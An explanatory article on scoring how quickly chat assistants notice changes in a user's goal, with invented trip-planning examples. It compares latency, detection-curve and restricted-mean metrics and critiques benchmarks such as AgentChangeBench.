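# Scoring how quickly an assistant detects a change in the user's goal, and weighing late switches against premature ones

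## What an intent shift is and the two ways an assistant can mishandle it

An intent shift is a change, partway through a conversation, in what a user wants from an AI assistant. For example, someone planning a holiday might pick a different city, a programmer might choose another name for a function, or a shopper might drop a price limit. Chat assistants that run on large language models use the earlier conversation as context for each answer, so the old request is still in their input after the user has moved on. An assistant can then make two kinds of error: it can keep working towards a goal the user has given up, or it can switch to a goal the user only mentioned. Researchers measure how often each error happens and how many messages pass before an assistant catches up. They need both measurements because an assistant that switches at every hint of a change will rarely be late but will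 often switch when the user's goal hasn't changed.

### Turns, replies and active intent

Each message from the user is a user turn, and the assistant answers each one with a single reply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, write the history at turn $k$ as

$$H_k = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, u_k),$$

where $u$ stands for a user message and $a$ for a reply. The assistant produces $a_k$ from that whole list. Only some of what the list contains still counts, and their name for the requirements that remain in effect is the active intent.

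They illustrate the term with a small purchase calculation. The user asks about 4 bags, for which the correct total is 300 dollars, and then raises the idea of buying 2. If the user decides to buy 2, the correct total becomes 150 dollars; otherwise it stays at 300. Both versions of the conversation contain the numbers 4 and 2 and are otherwise nearly identical. Only the user's decision determines which number belongs in the calculation, so a list of everything the user has mentioned is not enough to identify the active intent.

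### A task, its arguments and three transitions

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turn this idea into a formal state. At turn $t$ the user's intent is

$$\mathcal{I}_t = (f_t,\ C_t,\ C_t^{\text{rev}},\ y_t).$$

Here $f_t$ is the function, or the task the user wants done, and $C_t$ is the set of arguments, or the details of that task. The subset $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ contains the arguments the user has disclosed so far, and $y_t$ is the correct answer. In the paper's running example, the function is a restaurant search and the first argument is New York. The state can then change in three ways.

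In an *argument reveal*, the user discloses a detail that was true all along, such as "I am vegan." The function and the full set of arguments stay the same, and only $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ grows. An assistant that recommended a steakhouse just before the reveal was guessing from incomplete information. The user's goal did not change, so a reveal is not an intent shift, and there is no turn from which to start counting a delay in switching goals.

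An *argument revision* changes the goal. The task and the number of disclosed arguments stay the same, but at least one value changes, as when a user who said New York now says Brooklyn. In a *function switch*, the task itself changes, $f_t \neq f_{t-1}$. For example, the user stops searching for restaurants and asks to book a table at one. Some arguments carry over, because the booking is for the same vegan in the same city. The assistant has to drop the old task but keep the details that still apply, which may be part of why switches lowered scores the most in several of the tests that Tack and colleagues ran. With six transitions covering all three types, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics.

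The scheme has a gap. A revision leaves the number of disclosed arguments unchanged, so a user who simply withdraws a requirement fits none of the three transitions. Other benchmarks include this case. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupt agents in the middle of web-browsing tasks and call the removal of an earlier detail a retraction. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called IntentFlux, treats the intent as a set of goals $G$ and allows three edits to it:

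$$\text{Add}(g): G \cup \{g\}, \qquad \text{Delete}(g): G \setminus \{g\}, \qquad \text{Replace}(g,g'): (G \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}.$$

Delete supplies the missing withdrawal, which counts as an intent shift just as a revision does.

Added requirements are harder to classify. Suppose the user of the restaurant search writes "and keep it under 40 dollars". The user may have had that limit from the start and forgotten to say so, which makes the message a reveal, or may have just looked at a bank balance and changed the goal. Benchmark designers know which it is because they wrote the user's goals before they wrote the messages. Someone scoring real conversations usually can't tell, but can check whether the new message makes any earlier requirement void. If all the earlier requirements still stand, an assistant that ignores the addition has made an error of omission rather than followed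 an outdated goal. The term intent shift is therefore best kept for revisions, withdrawals and replaced tasks.

### Staying too long and switching too soon

Stale-goal persistence means continuing to act on an intent the user has replaced. Premature switching means acting on a new intent the user has not yet adopted or never adopts. The most common cause of premature switching is a rejected proposal, a change the user raises and then declines, such as the 2 bags in the version where the user keeps 4.

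Obeying a withdrawn requirement and obeying a rejected proposal are different errors that look alike in a transcript. In both cases, the assistant acts on something in the conversation that is not in effect. IntentFlux plants requirements that the user states and later withdraws. An assistant that still obeys one after the withdrawal shows stale-goal persistence, because the requirement was once in effect. Obeying a rejected proposal is a premature switch, since the user never adopted it. Chen and colleagues suggest that both errors come from what they call mentioned-as-in-effect confusion, in which the model treats what the user has said as what the user wants. If they are right, some models will make both errors at once, and a low rate of one will be poor evidence about the other.

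Timing matters even when the user ends up accepting the change. In the bag example the proposal comes in one message and the decision in the next. A reply that recalculates the order for 2 bags as though the matter were settled, while the user is still thinking it over, is premature, and the user's later yes does not make it less so. (Quoting both totals would be harmless.)

Stale-goal persistence can also occur when the assistant reads carefully. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) points out that a user may revise an intent and express only part of the update unless the agent asks, which leaves the agent's understanding "silently stale". The text may then contain nothing to alert the assistant to the change. In the example below, the user announces every shift in full, so that any wrong reply is the assistant's fault.

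### One conversation, two assistants

In an invented trip-planning conversation, a user sends the same 20 messages to two assistants, A and B, and each replies once to every message. A real user would complain if offered a hotel in the wrong city, but keeping the messages identical makes the assistants easier to compare. The true intent shifts come at turns 6 and 14, and turn 10 contains a rejected proposal.

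| User turn | What the user writes | Active intent | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Asks for a four-day itinerary for two; at turn 3 adds that one of them is vegetarian | Itinerary, Lisbon, May | correct | correct |
| 6 | "Let's do Porto instead of Lisbon" | Itinerary, Porto, May | correct | wrong: still Lisbon |
| 7 | Asks for a hotel near the river | same | correct | wrong: still Lisbon |
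| 8–9 | Asks about restaurants and museums | same | correct | correct |
| 10 | Wonders about going in June, then decides to stay with May | same | wrong: moves to June | correct |
| 11 | Asks for flight times | same | wrong: June flights | correct |
| 12–13 | Adjusts the order of the visits | same | correct | correct |
| 14 | Says the itinerary can be left as it is and asks for a comparison of travel insurance | Insurance comparison, Porto, May | correct | wrong: still the itinerary |
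| 15 | Asks for the result on one page | same | correct | wrong: a one-page itinerary |
| 16–20 | Asks further questions about the policies | same | correct | correct |

Turn 3 is a reveal, turn 6 is a revision, and turn 14 is a function switch in which the city, the month and the two travellers carry over into the new task. Assistant A acts on both shifts in its next reply. But it also switches to June, which the user had rejected in the same message, and doesn't return to May until turn 12. Assistant B never switches to June, but it acts on each shift two replies late.

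A gives 2 wrong replies out of 20 and B gives 4, so A is right 90% of the time and B 80%. All four of B's errors are stale replies, while both of A's come from a premature switch. The percentages would be the same even if the user had trusted A at turn 11 and bought non-refundable tickets for June.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a travel-planning benchmark, scores something close to these errors. It keeps a hidden record of the requirements that apply at every turn of 153 conversations, adding new ones and removing those the user revises or cancels. Its request fulfillment score measures whether a plan incorporates the changes new to that turn, and its intent preservation score measures whether the plan respects everything that continues to apply. B's reply to turn 6 would fail on request fulfillment, since Porto is the new item. By turn 7 Porto is an established requirement,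 so the Lisbon hotel would fail on intent preservation, as would A's move to June at turn 10. The two scores are more informative than a single accuracy figure, but either error can lower intent preservation, so someone still has to check whether the plan followed a goal the user had dropped or one the user never adopted.

### Hit, miss, false alarm, correct rejection

Signal detection theory offers a standard way to sort such outcomes. It developed in work on radar and perception, where an observer must repeatedly judge whether a faint signal is present. In *Beyond detection rate*, a primer for research on sustained attention, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) set out the four possibilities. If the signal is present, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. If the signal is absent, reporting one is a false alarm and not reporting one is a correct rejection.

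In a conversation, each user turn is one occasion and an intent shift is the signal. The assistant "reports" a shift when it replies as if the user's intent has changed. Of the 20 turns, 2 contain a shift and 18 do not, including turn 1, where nothing can have changed yet. A shift counts as a hit if the assistant acts on it at any point before the conversation ends, and as a miss otherwise.

| Outcome | Meaning in a conversation | A | B |
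|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | The user's intent shifts and the assistant takes up the shift | 2 | 2 |
| Miss | The user's intent shifts and the assistant never takes up the shift | 0 | 0 |
| False alarm | The assistant acts on a shift that did not occur | 1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | No shift occurs and the assistant acts on none | 17 | 18 |

A's false alarm is at turn 10. Its wrong reply to turn 11 continues the same mistake, which ends when A returns to May at turn 12, so the table counts one false alarm. A scorer who treated the return as another reported shift would count two. B deserves the most credit for its correct rejection at turn 10, since its other 17 were on turns where the user said nothing that resembled a change of plan. Neither assistant has a miss, but B would have missed the shift at turn 14 if the user had closed the window after turn 15.

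The four categories don't measure delay, so B has a perfect record on these counts even though it gave twice as many wrong replies as A. A stricter scorer might credit a shift only if the assistant takes it up in its reply to the turn where the shift occurs. B would then have two misses, at turns 6 and 14, and two false alarms, at turns 8 and 16, where it finally changes course although the user has changed nothing on those turns. The same transcript can therefore score perfectly or very badly, depending on how much delay the scorer allows.

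### What a yes/no measure leaves out

Some evaluation tools record much less than this. *User Intent Change*, a metric from the AI evaluation software company Galileo, gives a whole session a single value, true or false. The value is true if the user's main goal or workflow shifted significantly from the one stated at the start. The trip conversation would presumably be marked true, since the user moved from the itinerary to insurance. A and B would get the same value, because the metric describes what the user did and both assistants received identical messages. Galileo recommends the metric for checking whether people use an agent for different topics within one conversation, and the design is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how well an assistant follows its user.

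Asking about the assistant instead does not help much. Both A and B registered that the intent changed, and both acted on the wrong intent at some point. Asking whether the assistant ever adopted a rejected proposal does separate them, but an assistant that ignored every change the user made would pass that test along with B.

Skinner and Giesbrecht object to single yes/no measures in their own field on similar grounds. When people watching for rare targets start to catch fewer of them, the detection rate alone can't show whether they have become worse at telling target from background or simply want more evidence before they say yes. False alarms help to tell these apart, because poorer discrimination raises them and greater caution lowers them. A's two prompt hits are ambiguous in the same way. A may be good at recognising a change of mind, or it may act on anything that sounds like one,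 and the reply to turn 10 suggests the second. One rejected proposal is weak evidence either way, so a test would need many.

Scoring only the end of the conversation also fails to distinguish A from B. By turn 20 both assistants are comparing insurance for two people going to Porto in May, so both would get full marks. This kind of scoring is common in research. Tack and colleagues check the answer at the final turn, as do Chen and colleagues in their test with the bags, because a final answer is easy to verify automatically.

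## Turns to detection: when the count starts and when it stops

Detection latency is the number of turns from the shift turn to registration, the observable sign that the assistant has adopted the new intent. If $\tau$ is the shift turn and $r$ is the turn of the reply that registers the shift, then

$$L = r - \tau.$$

In the trip conversation, each user message has the same number as the reply to it. Assistant A answers the move to Porto with a Porto itinerary at turn 6, so its latency is $6 - 6 = 0$. Assistant B first plans for Porto at turn 8, so its latency is 2. Both latencies are easy to compute because the user announces the change in one sentence and every reply is clearly about one city or the other. In a less clear conversation, the scorer has to choose $\tau$ and $r$, and different choices can change the latency by several turns for the same transcript.

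### Three candidates for the shift turn

A researcher who writes the user's side of a test can take $\tau$ from the script. Often a second language model plays the user and works through a list of goals, and the *scripted turn* is the turn where it moves to the next goal. Someone who has only the transcript can look for the *announced turn*, where the user says the goal has changed. The *inferable turn* is the earliest turn at which a careful reader who has seen nothing later could work out the change.

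If the user announces the whole change at once, all three fall on the same message, provided that the simulated user follows its script, which it doesn't always do. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), a test of how customer-service agents handle changes of goal, includes a sample banking conversation whose script contains one shift, from unlocking a card to disputing a charge. But the simulated customer's first request is "Unlock my card, then file a dispute for an unauthorized charge." Both goals are in effect from that message on, so moving from the card to the dispute is not an intent shift. Near the end, the customer also asks about limits on wire transfers, which the script does not include. This is the only point where the customer asks for something new, and a scorer who relied on the script would have no $\tau$ for it.

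Speech researchers have faced the same problem at the scale of single words. A speaker who says "a table for four, sorry, for six" replaces "for four" with "for six". *Strongly Incremental Repair Detection* (2014) reports the average number of words a detector processes before it first flags such a repair, counted both from the start of the words taken back and from the start of the correction. A detector that reacts to "six" has used five words on the first count and two on the second. No listener could have noticed anything wrong during "for four", so the first count includes words for which the detector is not to blame. *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (2023) raises a similar objection about models that label a sentence word by word. It says it is somewhat unfair to expect a model to make its final decision before it has seen the input that determines the answer.

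That argument supports using the inferable turn, which also takes the most work to find. Annotators who know how a conversation ends may read hints into its earlier messages. Showing them one message at a time and asking after each whether the goal has changed prevents this, though they will still differ in how much evidence they want.

### Silent, gradual and reversed shifts

The choice of $\tau$ matters most when the user doesn't announce the change when it happens. In a variant of the trip conversation, the script has one of the two travellers drop out at turn 4, but the user doesn't mention it then. At turn 6 the user asks what one single room would cost, and at turn 9 writes "It's just me going now." An assistant that starts planning for one person at turn 7 has a latency of 3 from the scripted turn, 1 from the inferable turn (if the room question is sufficient evidence) and $-2$ from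 the announced turn.

The announced turn is the worst choice here, because it gives the assistant three turns of slack that an attentive one would not need. The other two fit together:

$$r - \tau_{\text{script}} = (\tau_{\text{infer}} - \tau_{\text{script}}) + (r - \tau_{\text{infer}}), \qquad 3 = 2 + 1.$$

For two turns the user gave no clue, and for one turn the assistant had a clue and did not act on it. The user lived with the wrong plan for all three, so the scripted turn is the right starting point for measuring the total delay, while the inferable turn isolates the part that the assistant could have avoided by reading better. (It might have shortened the rest by asking.)

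If an assistant switched to one traveller at turn 5, before anything in the conversation supported it, its latency would be 1 counted from the scripted change but $-1$ counted from the inferable turn. The negative value marks the switch as a lucky guess. Scorers should list negative latencies separately, because in an average they would cancel out real delays.

When a goal shifts gradually, no single turn marks the change. For example, a user might set a budget of 600 euros, pick a hotel at turn 5 that uses most of it, ask for a restaurant with a tasting menu at turn 8, and ask about business-class flights at turn 11. By then the user has dropped the price limit, but one reader will date the change to turn 8 and another to turn 11. Recording a single turn in a script would hide this disagreement.

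A spoken word, like a gradual shift in the user's goal, takes time to arrive, so *Assessing and Improving the Performance of Speech Recognition for Incremental Systems* (Baumann, Atterer and Schlangen, 2009) uses two starting points. It times a recogniser's first correct guess from the beginning of the word, and the moment when the guess stops changing from the end of the word. A scorer can do the same with a gradual shift, taking turn 5 as its beginning and turn 11 as its end. If an assistant drops the price limit at turn 9 and never brings it back, it first registered the shift 4 turns after the beginning and settled on it 2 turns before the end. The second value, $-2$, is valid, and speech recognisers also get values below zero when they settle on a word before the speaker has finished it. Whether the switch at turn 9 was good judgement or premature depends on whether the user would have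 agreed at that point, which a scorer can establish only from a script or by asking the user.

A user who returns to an earlier goal poses a different problem. Say the user switches from Lisbon to Porto at turn 6 and back to Lisbon at turn 9. An assistant that kept answering about Lisbon throughout is right again at turn 9, so a scorer who looks for the first Lisbon reply after the return will record a latency of 0, even though the assistant detected neither change. The scorer should therefore count a return only if the assistant had registered the shift before it. Otherwise, the scorer should record the move to Porto as missed and leave the return out of the latencies. AgentChangeBench does not test this case, but Rana and colleagues list partial returns to an earlier goal among their planned additions.

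For judging an assistant, the inferable turn is the best turn to start counting from, with the scripted turn reported alongside it wherever a script exists and the simulated user followed it. Tests in which the user announces every change can count from the announcement just as well.

### Acknowledgement, tool call, outcome

The other end of the count needs an event that a scorer can see. Rana and colleagues use three, in a measure they call Goal-Shift Recovery Turns. For a shift at turn $\tau$ to a new goal $g$, they define

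$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ack} &= \min\{t > \tau : \text{the agent explicitly acknowledges or targets } g\} - \tau,\\
\text{tool} &= \min\{t > \tau : \text{the agent calls a tool relevant to } g\} - \tau,\\
\text{outcome} &= \min\{t > \tau : \text{the evaluator marks } g \text{ as achieved}\} - \tau.
\end{aligned}$$

A tool is a function that the agent can run, such as a flight search or a cancellation. If one of the events never happens, its time is infinite. In the paper's example, the user changes goal at turn 10, and the agent acknowledges the new goal at turn 12, makes its first relevant tool call at turn 13 and achieves the outcome at turn 15. The three times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

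Acknowledgement is usually the earliest of these events and always the easiest to produce. An agent can write "Of course, let's look at your baggage" and then go on with the cancellation it was already working on. A tool call is better evidence because it shows what the agent is doing, but some tools serve several goals. The airline agents in the benchmark need the same function to retrieve reservation details whether they are changing a flight, adding a bag or cancelling, so a call to it just after a shift may belong to the old goal.

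Users care about the outcome, but its timing depends heavily on how much work the new goal takes. In the sample banking conversation, the customer asks for the card to be unlocked in the first message, and the agent unlocks it in reply to the fourth, after checking the customer's identity and asking for confirmation. The goal had not shifted, so those turns were ordinary procedure. To isolate the delay caused by a shift, a tester could give the same agent the new goal at the start of a fresh conversation, count the turns it needs, and subtract that number from the count after the shift.

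The most useful stopping point is the first reply that acts on the new goal, either through a tool call with the new values or through content that fits only that goal. This was the rule for A and B, whose replies were either about Porto or not. An earlier acknowledgement is worth recording separately, because a long gap between acknowledging a change and acting on it is also a fault.

### Whether an immediate reply scores 0 or 1

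The inequality $t > \tau$ is strict, so no event in AgentChangeBench can have a time of 0. In the trip conversation, however, an immediate reply scores 0 because it has the same turn number as the message it answers. The size of the difference between the two counts depends on how a benchmark numbers its turns.

| How the turns are numbered | Assistant acts on the shift in its first reply | In its second reply | In its third reply |
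|---|---|---|---|
| A message and its reply share a number | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Only replies count, starting from 1 after the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Every message has its own number | 1 | 3 | 5 |

So a reported latency of 1 can mean either that the assistant was as fast as possible or that it replied once to the wrong goal.

Rana and colleagues refer to "subsequent agent turns", which suggests counting the agent's replies from 1. Their worked example fits that reading, because the agent acknowledges the change in its second reply. The example does not fit a scheme that numbers every message when user and agent strictly alternate, because turn 12 would then belong to the user. It would be possible if a message and its reply shared a number, but the strict inequality would then exclude the agent's immediate reply at turn 10. An agent that changed course at once and an agent that did so one reply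 later could then both score 1. In one of the paper's shorter illustrations, the user asks "Actually, can we do something else first?" and the agent is still listing transactions two turns later, yet the paper gives an acknowledgement time of 2. By the formula, the time should be longer, because the agent has not yet acknowledged the request.

Tool use can inflate the count too. If every tool call and result counts as a turn, an agent that makes three lookups before it answers will seem slower than one that guesses. Counting only the replies that reach the user avoids this.

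An assistant that acts on the shift in its first reply should score 0. The latency then counts the replies the assistant gave after the shift without acting on it, and this count means the same in any transcript. On the most likely reading of AgentChangeBench, subtracting 1 converts its times to this scale, so (2, 3, 5) becomes (1, 2, 4).

### What AgentChangeBench found

Rana and colleagues presented the benchmark at a 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions. It has 50 tasks in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail, 315 in total. The simulated customers have five personas, among them an impatient business traveller, an easily distracted parent and a nervous customer who wants proof that everything is secure. Each task has an ordered list of goals that the agent never sees, for example authentication, then transactions, then a dispute. The customer moves to the next goal after four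 messages on the same one, after a helpful step by the agent, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

Rana and colleagues note that the customers often signal their shifts explicitly and that the benchmark does not test implicit ones. Many of the shifts are also easy because the customer is closer to working through a list of requests than to changing their mind. A customer who answers "anything else?" with a new request has usually finished with the old one, so the agent has little reason to continue with it.

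The benchmark uses a language model to determine $\tau$ instead of taking it directly from the script. After each conversation ends, the model reads the whole transcript and the list of permitted goals, decides where the shifts occurred, and gives the turns of the acknowledgement, the tool call and the outcome. The same model therefore sets both the start and end of every latency with hindsight, and if it dates a shift one turn too early, all three latencies grow by one turn. The paper mentions an analysis of agreement between raters but reports no figures from it.

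The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are mainly useful for seeing how the measure behaves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared as follows on the airline tasks written for the benchmark.

| New airline tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Goal shifts | 90 | 101 |
| Recovered | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Transferred to a human | 7.8% | 19.8% |
| Task success | 59.5% | 69.9% |

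GPT-4o scored 13 points higher than Claude on recovery but 10 points lower on task success. Task success is a weighted average of correct actions (45%), compliance with the expected behaviour (30%) and conveying the required information (25%). Claude did better on all three. For instance, it conveyed 61.6% of the required information, compared with 41.8% for GPT-4o.

The definition of "recovered" explains most of the puzzle. A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal at any later point and does not transfer the customer to a human. The tool and outcome times don't affect this, so a shift counts as recovered even if the agent gets the new request wrong after acknowledging it, or takes ten turns to acknowledge it. Rana and colleagues criticise an older reliability score for treating an agent that meanders for ten turns like one that adapts at once, and their recovery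 rate has the same defect. The turn counts don't have this defect, but the paper shows them only in a chart, while its tables give the rates.

The rule about transfers matters even more than the rule about acknowledgement. Converted into counts, the results show that GPT-4o recovered 83 of its 90 shifts and transferred the customer in the other 7. Claude recovered 80 of 101, transferred the customer in 20, and left one unacknowledged without a transfer. The two models differ almost entirely in how often they transferred the customer, and the figures give almost no information about which one noticed changes sooner. The pattern holds in every domain with figures, where recovered and transferred shifts together make up 96% to 100% of the total for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that the researchers ran only once per task, had somewhat more shifts that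 were neither recovered nor transferred, about 8.5% in banking.

An agent can transfer a customer even after promptly detecting a shift in the customer's goal. In the sample banking conversation, the agent immediately took up the question about wire transfers, looked up the account, found that it had no access to the limits, and transferred the customer. The recovery rule counts this as a failure, although the agent understood what the customer wanted. An evaluation of detection should count the acknowledgement and report the transfer separately.

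Two further sets of numbers are too uncertain to use. The abstract gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a recovery rate of 48.6% on the new airline tasks, but that entry is blank in the detailed results because, according to the appendix, the researchers lacked the credits to assess it. The recovery rates by persona also differ between the table and the text beneath it. For the nervous customer, the rate is 58.5% in one and 79.3% in the other.

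A difference between rankings by overall success and by recovery is not in itself a reason to doubt the results. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) compared memory systems for AI agents by accuracy over long conversations and by recovery after a shift. For simple word-matching methods on one dataset, the two rankings had a correlation of $-0.30$ when an interruption occurred, where 1 would mean the same order and $-1$ the exact reverse. A second dataset showed a smaller reversal. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of recovery, an assumption also built into AgentChangeBench. But AgentChangeBench's recovery rate reflects both detection and a policy on handing customers over, so the reversal between GPT-4o and Claude can't be attributed to detection speed.

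### First registration and lasting registration

All three AgentChangeBench times stop at the first event of their kind, so an agent that adopts the new goal and then returns to the old one keeps its good score. In the trip conversation, a third assistant, C, might answer the user's change to Porto with a Porto itinerary, offer a Lisbon hotel at turn 7, and return to Porto for good at turn 8. C first registers the change as quickly as A does, but a user would not consider it as reliable.

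Researchers working on incremental dialogue systems, which start to process speech before the speaker has finished, needed this distinction early on. *Evaluation and Optimisation of Incremental Processors* (Baumann, Buß and Schlangen, 2011) defines metrics for systems that must be both accurate and quick while their input is still arriving and may change. *Incremental Processing*, a short poster on these metrics by Böhm and Möllers, lists the first occurrence of a piece of output and the final decision on it as separate timing measures. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) restates the definition of *correction time* as the time from the first occurrence to the final decision.

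Baumann and colleagues (2009) illustrate correction time with the German word "zwei". A recogniser first outputs "zwei" at step 7, switches briefly to "zwar", and returns to "zwei" for good at step 9, which gives a correction time of 2. A correction time of 0 means the first correct guess was also the last. This was true of 58.6% of the words in their recordings.

In conversations, the first occurrence becomes *first registration*, the first reply that acts on the new intent. The final decision becomes *lasting registration*, the first reply from which the assistant keeps acting on the new intent until the user changes it again or the conversation ends. The speech researchers compare each guess with the recogniser's own final output because they want to separate timing from accuracy. An assistant can settle on the wrong goal, so its replies have to be compared with what the user wants instead.

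The other quantity they track is *edit overhead*, the share of changes that were unnecessary. Their recogniser had an edit overhead of 90.5%, or about nine superfluous changes for each one it needed. *EMSDialog* (2026), which deals with simulated conversations in emergency medicine, adapts the idea to models that commit to a label during a conversation. If the label changes $n$ times after the first commitment, then for $n > 0$

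$$\text{EO} = \frac{n - c}{n},$$

where $c$ is 1 if the first label was wrong and the model later reached the right one, and 0 otherwise. With no changes at all, EO is 0 for a correct first label and 1 for a wrong one. Treating the city in each reply from turn 6 on as the label gives these results for the three assistants.

| Assistant | City in replies 6 to 9 | First registration | Lasting registration | Correction time | Edit overhead |
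|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Porto, Porto, Porto, Porto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Lisbon, Lisbon, Porto, Porto | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Porto, Lisbon, Porto, Porto | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

B switches late but stays with the new goal, while C switches early and then relapses. First registration alone makes C look like A, and lasting registration alone makes C look like B, even though C gave one wrong reply and B gave two. Edit overhead separates C from the other two but doesn't distinguish A from B, because B's only change was a necessary one. *Incremental Natural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, makes the same point with three systems whose final output is perfect. Some revise their output along the way and another delivers it late, so separate measures are needed to catch both problems. For intent shifts, first and lasting registration together are enough for most purposes, because the difference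 between them already shows whether the assistant relapsed. Edit overhead adds information when an assistant goes back and forth several times.

Nobody can confirm lasting registration until the next shift or the end of the conversation. When a shift comes near the end, one correct reply may be the only evidence that the change lasted. Baumann and colleagues also had to decide when to trust a guess, so they plotted how long correct guesses took to become final. About 90% were final within 320 milliseconds. A tester with enough conversations could plot the same curve in turns, showing how often assistants relapse one, two or three replies after they first take up a new goal, and use it to decide how many correct replies in a row to require. Without such data, a requirement of two or three replies is only a convention, and the tester should report how many shifts came too late in the conversation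 to meet it.

### How to count a clarifying question

Unlike a speech recogniser, an assistant can ask the user whether the goal has changed. In the silent shift above, the user is planning a trip for two and asks at turn 6 what a single room costs. The assistant might reply, "Are you travelling alone now?" It has then noticed a possible change without adopting the new intent, which would be a mistake if the user were only curious about the price.

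A clarifying question should therefore not count as registration, nor as a stale reply unless the assistant keeps serving the old goal in the same message. It is better to record the question as a separate event and report two latencies, one to the first question about the change and one to the first reply that acts on it. If the user answers "yes" at turn 7 and the assistant then plans for one person, the question has a latency of 0 from the inferable turn and the registration a latency of 1. The user has also stated the change two turns earlier than in the version without a question.

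The same rule counts an unnecessary question as a delay caused by the assistant. If the user writes "Let's do Porto instead of Lisbon" and the assistant asks whether it should switch to Porto, it registers the change one turn late. With a rejected proposal, such as the trip in June, asking a question does not count as a premature switch, because the assistant has not acted on the proposal.

A question counts as detection only if it names the possible change. "Anything else?" doesn't, and rewarding it would be especially misleading in AgentChangeBench, where it prompts the simulated customer to move to the next goal. The benchmark has no separate category for questions, so its judge has to decide whether "Would you like to dispute this charge?" acknowledges the new goal. A generous judge would favour agents that ask constantly. On the new retail tasks, GPT-4o gave the customer only 11.4% of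 the required information, which Rana and colleagues attribute to excessive requests for confirmation.

A scorer also has to count the questions an assistant asks when nothing has changed, because an assistant that queried every message would have a question latency of 0 on every shift and would exhaust its user. How heavily to weigh these questions depends on how much asking burdens the user compared with a wrong reply. The test must also let the user answer. In a conversation with fixed messages, like the one that A, B and C received, the user's next message doesn't respond to whatever the assistant asked, so asking can only lose time. A simulated user that answers questions removes that penalty, but different assistants then no longer face identical conversations.

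## Shifts that are never detected, and why average latency misleads

A shift that an assistant never detects has no latency. Anyone averaging latency must decide how to count these missed shifts, and that decision can change which assistant looks fastest.

### What missed shifts do to the mean

Suppose three more assistants, D, E and F, face the same ten shifts in ten conversations. Each conversation leaves room for six replies, starting with the reply to the shift turn. D acts at once on the four shifts that the user announces most plainly and never acts on the other six. E also acts at once on those four, acts later on five others, and misses one. F acts on every shift, but only after two or three replies that serve the old goal.

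| Assistant | Latencies on the ten shifts | Mean without the missed shifts | Mean if a miss counts as 6 | Mean if a miss counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, six missed | 0 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, one missed | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| F | 2 five times, 3 five times | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the scorer drops missed shifts, D gets a perfect mean of 0 even though it missed six of the ten. The mean can also improve when an assistant misses more shifts. If E had missed the shift that it took four replies to detect, its mean would have fallen from 1.3 to 1.0.

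A scorer could instead give every missed shift an infinite latency. That is a fair way to record one missed shift, but a single infinite value makes the mean infinite, so D, with six misses, and E, with one, would tie.

Counting a miss as the length of the conversation keeps the mean finite but makes the ranking depend on that length. With six replies, E has a lower mean than F. If the same conversations had gone on for 20 replies and the missed shifts had stayed missed, E's mean would have risen to 3.2 and F would be ahead, although neither assistant handled any shift differently. Real chats also vary in length, so a shift missed in a chat that the user abandons after two replies would count as 2, better than the 3 that F often gets for a late but successful switch.

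### Detection curves, medians and restricted means

A *cumulative detection curve* avoids these problems by showing what share of all shifts the assistant has registered by each point. For $N$ shifts with latencies $L_i$, where a missed shift has $L_i = \infty$,

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[L_i \le k].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A missed shift never adds to the sum but still counts in $N$, so it lowers the curve.

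| Assistant | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| E | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| F | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A curve flattens at the share of shifts the assistant ever detects, and its steepness before that shows how quickly the assistant detects them. The curves for E and F cross between $k=2$ and $k=3$, so neither assistant is better at every point. E is better for a user who will wait for only one or two replies, and F is better for one who can't tolerate a shift never being detected.

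The median latency is the smallest $k$ at which the curve reaches 50%. It is 1 for E and 2 for F, and D has none because its curve never gets that high. The median can be computed even when some latencies are infinite, because it depends only on when half the shifts have been detected. This also means it is unaffected by how slow the other half are, so E's median would still be 1 if it had never detected the last five shifts.

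A *restricted mean* uses all the shifts but stops counting at a fixed horizon of $K$ replies:

$$\text{RM}(K) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(L_i, K) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl(1 - P(k)\bigr).$$

The two sums are equal because $1 - P(k)$ is the share of shifts still unregistered at latency $k$, and each of those adds one more reply to the count. For E with $K=6$, the second sum is $0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8$. So of the first six replies after a shift, E gives 1.8 on average before it acts on the new goal. (An assistant that relapses, as C did earlier, will give more stale replies than this unless the scorer uses lasting registration.)

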